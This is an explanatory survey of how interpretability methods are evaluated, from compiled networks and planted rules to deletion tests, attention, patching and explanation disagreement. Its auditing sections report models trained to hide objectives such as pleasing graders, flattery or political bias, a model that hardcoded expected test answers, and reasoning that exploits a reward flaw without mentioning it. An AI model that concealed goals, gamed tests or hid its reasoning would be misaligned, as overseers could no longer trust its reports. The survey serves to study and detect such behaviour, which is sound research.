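Researchers who plant a cue in the input know which part of the input matters, but not which steps the network takes. With a compiled network, they know the steps too. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The weights come from the program rather than from training, so researchers know exactly where the network stores each intermediate result.

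Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in activation space, so its networks are tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, from 2024, reduces this difference by training networks to follow a known circuit. Swapping an activation between two runs must change the output in the same way as swapping the matching variable in the program, and components outside the circuit must not affect the output.

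The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) consists mostly of ordinary language models but includes an InterpBench network. One part tests whether tools can find the circuit for a task, and the other tests whether they can find where a model stores a given variable. Gradient-based estimates of patching effects were among the best tools for finding circuits. The best method for finding variables was trained on labelled examples, and SAE entries did no better than single neurons. Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Its rankings therefore depend partly on tests by intervention, which the next section covers.

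### Decision rules in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules that a person could state in a sentence. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten items of information. Each copy followed a random decision tree that used between one and four of the items. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations that cited unrelated items, and some learned no explanation.

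A stronger language model, GPT-5.1, saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another model used this rule to predict the other 90 decisions. The table gives the percentage it got right:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
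| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE entries with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching refines the gradient method. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations would predict if they came from the last layer. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. Otherwise, only the two gradient methods clearly helped.

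Zhong and colleagues found a reason for the difference. Whether an item was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which item was being scored, whether or not the decision depended on that item.

Even the gain from relevance patching has another possible explanation. A simple program that knew the rule was a decision tree, but saw only the ten decisions, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. When the explanations were false, it did about as well as relevance patching, which scored 78.7%. Some apparent insight into a model's internals may therefore be no more useful than a good guess about the form of the answer. Relevance patching was more useful for naming the relevant items. For models without explanations, it raised GPT-5.1's result from 61.6% to 78.4% on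 a score that combines missed items and false alarms.

### Models with hidden habits

In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what a model has learned to hide. In 2025, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the models that grade it, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result shows that the extra access helped, but not whether the help came from the weights or the data.

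Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to admit to it. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

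With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three most helpful tools use another model to write many unusual prompts. Success rose to 58.0% with the tool that makes the target continue plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% with the one that makes the target write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that sets the first words of the target's reply.

Tools that read or change activations helped with some groups of models and hurt with others. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five such tools, including SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the investigator's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. For models with the stronger training, which also penalised confessions directly, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage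 points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

The tools can supply real clues. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But the best prompting tools led to 15 successes, so looking inside the model was not necessary. Another model cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE pointed to programming problems with fixed input and output formats, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A low success rate can therefore result from the investigator's choices as well as from the tool.

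### Does the way of planting decide the result?

The main objection to all these tests is that a network may store a planted fact differently from something it learns in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest this, since text completion worked best on models that had learned their habit from documents, which are also plain text. The tool may have succeeded by making the model repeat the kind of text used to plant the habit.

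Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the method that made a habit easiest to detect often differed between models and between tools. Reordering the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

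Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model of a different design learns from the answers of a model that already has the habit. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. They suggest that the artificial training texts leave traces separate from the habit, and that distillation does not pass these on. Success on directly trained models may therefore come partly from detecting these traces. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

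Zhong and colleagues accept that planted rules are unrealistic but argue that failures are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a controlled setting is unlikely to find something subtler in a real model. This holds only if the planted rule is easier for the tool to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason to doubt that it is easier in Zhong and colleagues' models. Training them to answer only yes or no had damaged other abilities, and their scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's.

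Wang and colleagues planted the same rules in 80 models again, using a gentler method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The retrained models kept more of their abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so some of its failures may have come from damage to the models. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that planting a fact can make it harder to find as well as easier.

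The damage is at least measurable. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted habit still converses, reasons and answers factual questions like the original. They also suggest averaging its weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The planted habit is at full strength when q = 1 and gone when q = 0. A value in between can keep most of the habit while undoing some of the damage.

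The objection therefore applies more to some results than to others. It hardly affects the experiment with 3,200 features, because those activations had exactly the structure that SAEs assume, and the experiment tested only the claim that good reconstruction implies recovery. It applies more to the failures in Zhong and colleagues' damaged models, and most to any claim that a tool which finds planted habits will find natural ones.

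Evidence on natural behaviour supports that last doubt. In the prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the same kinds of tools did not improve predictions, even when the researchers switched to predicting models from two other companies or searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes supplied a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised, and sometimes misled the predictor. However, predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden habit. The researchers also allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could change activations could have come close to running the experiment itself.

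## Does changing what the explanation points to change the output?

If an explanation names a pixel, a word or an internal component as important to an output, then changing that part should change the output. Researchers can test this on any model, even one whose workings nobody knows. If the output changes, the part matters under that particular intervention. But it may play a different role when nothing has been altered, and most disputes about these tests concern that possibility.

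### Deleting pixels and words

The deletion test ranks the parts of an input by attribution, removes them one at a time from highest to lowest, and records the model's score after each step. Suppose a picture has four patches. Under one ranking, the probability of "bird" goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the patches are removed, an average of 0.34. Under another, it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 0.58. The first ranking is better because the score falls sooner. The insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher average is better.

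In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used a test of this kind instead of judging explanations by eye. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, did better on this test than plain gradient maps across three collections of photographs.

For text, researchers often use two scores, whose definitions appear in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021):

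comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer. In the earlier "not good" example, we can treat one minus the score as the probability of "negative", which is 0.9 for the full text. If the explanation highlights "not", comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If it highlights "good", the two values swap. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so "not" is the better explanation by both measures.

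### When the damage itself lowers the score

As with LIME's greyed-out patches, a fall in the score may come from the lost evidence or from the damage itself.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from not having been trained on photographs like these.

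The problem also arises with molecules and text. *GInX-Eval* (2023) examined networks that classify molecules as toxic or non-toxic. The fragments that explanation methods identified as the reason for a "toxic" label produced activations more like those of non-toxic molecules. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that replacing words with a padding token favours methods that highlight words unlike that token.

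The choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores best. Suppose a linear model's score is 3x₁ + x₂, with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 6. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 6, so x₂ should rank first. But if the tester instead adds the same amount of noise to each input, x₁ moves the score three times as much as x₂ does, so x₁ should rank first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that for linear models, Integrated Gradients is among the best methods under deletion with zeros, while plain gradients are among the best under added noise. On a real image network, the deletion test's ranking of more than 15 methods also changed with the replacement.

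Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this steadiness came from a flaw in the test. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike natural ones, so methods score well mainly by quickly making a strange picture look normal to the network. None of the usual replacements both removed information well and kept the picture natural. Picard and colleagues proposed generating a replacement from the network itself, which improved the trade-off but makes the test depend on another optimisation procedure.

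Researchers still use both curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion average from the insertion average. It repeats the test with a second kind of replacement because the choice of replacement affects the results. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and counts how often the answer changes.

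### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to train a new network on the damaged pictures, so that holes are no longer a surprise. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
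4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

They first tried the method on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which carried information, and ranked the variables in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. When they removed variables in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative variables were gone.

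They then tested 18 versions of common methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of a picture, did not help. Two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad measures how much they vary.

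Retraining fixes one problem but creates another, because the network being tested is no longer the one the method explained. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the result then gives no information about the deployed model. In the earlier bank example, applicants rent if and only if they have missed a payment. If the bank's model uses only missed payments, a correct explanation ranks that input first. But a model retrained without that input will learn to use housing instead and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the same score as a useless one.

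Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both points. They argued that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels, and that testing at several levels of removal can reveal redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. The first argument is weaker than it looks. If only missed payments predict default in the data, a program that always names missed payments will get an excellent score whatever model it is given, even a bad one that uses housing.

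Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by blurring attribution maps with a filter that had no access to the network or the picture, so it could not add information about either. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant of the test designed to reduce its biases.

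The shape of the deleted area explains much of this. When Song and colleagues deleted a random half of the pixels in photographs of birds, retrained networks still classified 71% correctly. When they deleted a random rectangle of the same size, accuracy fell to 28%. Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, but a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head.

This makes the 2018 ranking harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels. The winners may have found what the network used, or they may have benefited from removing pixels in compact regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same pattern. Its own method was slightly behind Grad-CAM until smoothing its maps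 brought the two level.

### Is attention an explanation?

Many language models contain an attention step, which gives each word a weight. In the text classifiers of the late 2010s, the network first turned each word into a list of numbers hᵢ, then combined the lists into a summary from which it made its decision:

s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made explanation. Researchers often displayed them as one.

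In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. They then kept a trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for the most different weights that left the output almost the same. The search often found very different weights. They argued that if such different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights cannot be the reason for it.

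This can happen if the lists for "brilliant" and "moving" are nearly identical, because swapping their weights then barely changes s. The networks also mixed information between neighbouring words before the attention step, so a high weight on "by" could pass on information about "brilliant".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights using parts trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parts and searched for new weights separately for each text. This showed that other weights could produce the same prediction, but not that any trained model would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't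 the only one.

They ran four tests. In the first, they trained networks that had to give every word the same weight. On two sets of news articles, this made almost no difference, so those datasets could not be used to settle anything about attention. In the second, they trained the same network from eight random starting points. For one of the medical tasks, the weights already varied a great deal from run to run, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives less remarkable.

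The third test asked whether the weights carry information that another model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that looked at each word without its neighbours. For the fourth, they trained a complete rival network to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights, by minimising

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

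This succeeded too. The rivals predicted about as well as the originals with clearly different weights, although on most datasets the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested without harming the imitation. The table shows how well the simpler network did with each set of weights, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
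|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful on all four tasks, and the rival's were much worse on three of them, so attention weights are not arbitrary. But a weight can reflect which words matter in general without showing how this network reached this decision, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the rival weights should make anyone who wants one faithful interpretation cautious. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

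Later experiments supported the sceptics on faithfulness. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test that removes words in order of importance and records how soon the decision changes. In this test, attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than the weights alone. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that other researchers trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. It also notes that the debate mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention step, unlike transformers.

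Researchers treat attention more cautiously in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. On the prompts where most failures occurred, attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. The paper calls attention a routing signal, meaning that it shows where information could come from but not whether the model used it.

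### Removing a property from the activations

A probe can find a property in a network's activations even if the network never uses it. To test for use, researchers remove the property and see whether the output changes. If a probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and repeat this with new probes until none of them can find the property. In the earlier loan model, this would delete the number that records housing, and no decision would change.

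Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this method, amnesic probing, to the language model BERT in 2021. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt the model's word predictions.

A change in the output is harder to interpret than no change. The loan model uses only its first number, for missed payments, and ignores its second, for housing. If the two usually go together among applicants, a probe for housing may rely on both, with w = (0.6, 0.8). For an applicant with activations (1, 0), removing that direction gives (0.64, −0.48). The first number has fallen from 1 to 0.64, so the model's decisions may change even though it ignores housing. As a control, researchers can remove an equal number of random directions. This measures the effect of general damage, but it would not show that the change came from missed payments rather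 than housing, because random directions rarely align with missed payments.

### Networks that compensate

Removing a component can also have too little effect to show how much it normally contributes. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often took over part of its work. They named this the hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that would have been an obvious cause of such backups.

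Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score of the correct word. If someone removes the layer, a later layer that had contributed nothing adds 2, so the final score falls by only 1. An analyst who looks only at the output will put the removed layer's importance at 1. That correctly measures the effect of removing the layer, but not the 3 it contributed in the original run.

McGrath and colleagues also found that some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading word. If removing an earlier layer weakens that word, these late layers lower its score by less, so the total drop is smaller. A small effect in an ablation test is therefore weak evidence that a component did not contribute to the output. Analysts can also measure each layer's direct contribution, or remove several components together, though the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

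### Patching through an unused pathway

Patching can produce the opposite error, where changing a part that normally does nothing has a large effect. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the problem in 2023.

Suppose one layer of a loan model outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, but the next layer ignores it, because the model gets this information by another route. The second is always 0 on real applicants, but the next layer would add it to the risk score if it ever changed. A researcher takes a run for a reliable applicant, with activations (0, 0), and patches in values from a run for one who has missed a payment, with activations (1, 0):

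| What the researcher patches | Activations afterwards | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, halfway between the two | (½, ½) | +½ |

Patching along the diagonal direction adds half of the difference in the first number to the second. The risk score rises because the patch has activated a pathway that no real applicant activates, but the researcher may mistakenly report having found where the model uses missed payments. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily find such a diagonal. One warning sign is that patching this direction changes the output more than patching the entire layer that contains it.

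In a reply published in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their patches. The first objection has some merit, because a network may spread a concept over several neurons and the next layer may read only some of them. A correct direction for that concept will then have an unused part, like the diagonal in the table. But a change in the output after patching a direction still doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. To support that claim, researchers also have to check that the part the next layer reads varies on ordinary inputs.

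Something similar can happen with pixels. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) wrote a program that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score. It beat every other method, but its maps were fragmented, and it could make a network recognise the target object in an all-black picture. When they removed the channels (grids of activations) that supported the prediction on the normal photograph, about 80% of the insertion score remained. The selected pixels therefore controlled the output largely through channels that the normal prediction did not depend on. When they stopped the search from pushing activations away from their normal values, the score depended on the normal channels again.

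### Testing a model's stated reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning seems to explain the answer, and researchers can test this kind of explanation by intervention too. They usually ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer.

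Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. James Chua and Owain Evans ran a similar test the same year. The table gives the share of hint-driven answers in which the model acknowledged the hint:

| Test | Model | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
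| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | DeepSeek R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek V3, not trained to reason at length | 7% |

DeepSeek R1 appears twice with quite different rates, so a model's percentage is meaningful only alongside the hints used and the standard for counting an admission. The rates also depended heavily on the type of hint. When the prompt claimed to contain an answer obtained through unauthorised access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this 41% of the time and DeepSeek R1 19%, although R1 had the higher rate overall.

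Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Someone reading only that reasoning would have seen ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answers.

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the failure still occurs. In the example described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because of a reward it never mentioned.

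A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so an explanation that omits the hint may still list other steps the model used. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR tested models with hints that were hard to decode. The models almost always wrote out how they used these hints, presumably because they could not decode them otherwise. Stated reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for long calculations than for simple influences such as flattery, a bribe or a stereotype.

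In a more direct test in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting a mistake before letting the models answer. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Some models carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of in words, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites findings from 2026 that these hidden steps, too, often do not cause the answers that follow them.

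## Can one behaviour have several equally good explanations?

Two explanations of the same decision can pass the same tests and still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

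### How often popular methods disagree

Nearly all the interviewees expected different methods to give different numbers, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. They cared about which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six scores, four of which compare the top k inputs. Suppose two methods explain why a bank refused a loan, and k is 3. A plus sign means that the input counted towards refusal:

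| Position | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payments (+) | income (−) |
| 2 | income (−) | missed payments (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | renting (+) |

The lists share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 2/3. Both shared inputs have matching signs, so sign agreement is also 2/3. No input has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is zero, and so is the strictest score, which requires the same position and the same sign. The other two scores compare the order of any inputs the user chooses.

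Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but these two groups disagreed with each other. This makes sense because the first group measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the second estimates how much each input contributed to the output.

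The methods disagreed more when the model had more inputs. On a model that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no correlation over single pixels (0.001).

In some of these disagreements, both explanations are correct. In the "not good" example, two methods gave "good" opposite signs, and both were right because they measured different things. But a user who does not know what each method measures still has to choose between them.

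To see how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. In about another third, they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements in their own work, but that figure comes from only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity.

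*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but the methods could agree on a wrong one. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that agreement between methods is a sound test only if one of them is already close to ideal.

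Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. *Signal or noise?* reports that attribution maps for heart recordings had an average correlation of only 0.52 between models trained from different random starting points. All the models predicted well, and accurate models can rely on different parts of a recording, so each map might correctly describe its own model. Whether or not the maps are correct, their differences would make it hard for a doctor to learn from them which parts of a heartbeat matter.

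### One attribution, many models

The reverse can happen too, with one attribution fitting models that behave in opposite ways. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this limits what anyone can infer from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** as with Shapley values, φ₁ + … + φₘ = b(x) − average of b over the baseline.
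- **Linearity:** if the model only adds up separate effects, b(x) = b₁(x₁) + … + bₘ(xₘ), then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the input and that the class of possible models is rich. A rich class contains models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made up of simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

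The user's task is to decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, such as "a slightly higher income raises the score" and "a slightly higher income lowers it". The user sees only the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by the worst case:

specificity = the lowest chance of accepting the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

sensitivity = the lowest chance of accepting the second hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

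Under the theorem, specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1. Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose three models score loan applicants by income alone, the applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is 20,000:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
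| 38,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 42,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Attribution of income** | **+0.2** | **+0.2** | **+0.2** |

Completeness requires income to get an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 in all three models. But a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C. With more inputs, linearity reduces the problem to this one-input case, because a rich class of models includes some that depend on only one input.

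People do draw the inference the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. If the baseline score in the table were 0.5, income would get zero in all three models, although it matters in two of them.

A worst-case theorem might not reveal much about ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tried to predict the effect from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test varied single pixels, so it is weaker evidence about larger regions.

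The theorem does not imply that the attributions are wrong. In the table, +0.2 is the amount by which the applicant's score exceeds the baseline score. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the effect of each input. Gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes.

Users can answer the original question by running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether any of ten watermark pixels affects an output, and the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of effects above a chosen size, with no false alarms. The method works because the user has stated exactly what they want to know.

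### Many circuits in a small network

Researchers who can see a network's activations have more evidence than its inputs and outputs alone provide, but they may still find several explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, a statistical term meaning that the evidence singles out one. They counted two explanations as incompatible only if both had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

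One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The researchers tried to find out which gates the network used, and where.

They first searched for circuits by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates wherever the activations allowed it. Each circuit had about 536 valid labellings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

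They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. This search used a stricter test called an interchange intervention, which InterpBench also relies on. To pass, swapping an activation between two runs must have the same effect as swapping the matching step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

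Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had only one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each reproduced those layers' part of the calculation. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the full network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

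### When the mapping does the work

A network may spread one step of an algorithm over many neurons. To find such a step, researchers train an alignment map, a function that turns a layer's activations into new variables and back. They perform the interchange intervention on one of these variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store concepts as directions in activation space.

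Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
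4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain the result. Because each input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's step itself. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a calculation that the map performed.

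The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues did learn some. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". They tested an algorithm whose one intermediate step records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted language models with random weights perfectly on new examples. It also fitted two small trained models that could not do the task, though less well.

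Flexible maps did not always succeed. On a different task, one algorithm never got much above 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still too simple. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the trained language model. As training continued, simpler and simpler maps were enough, which suggests that the model was learning to store the order of the names in an accessible form.

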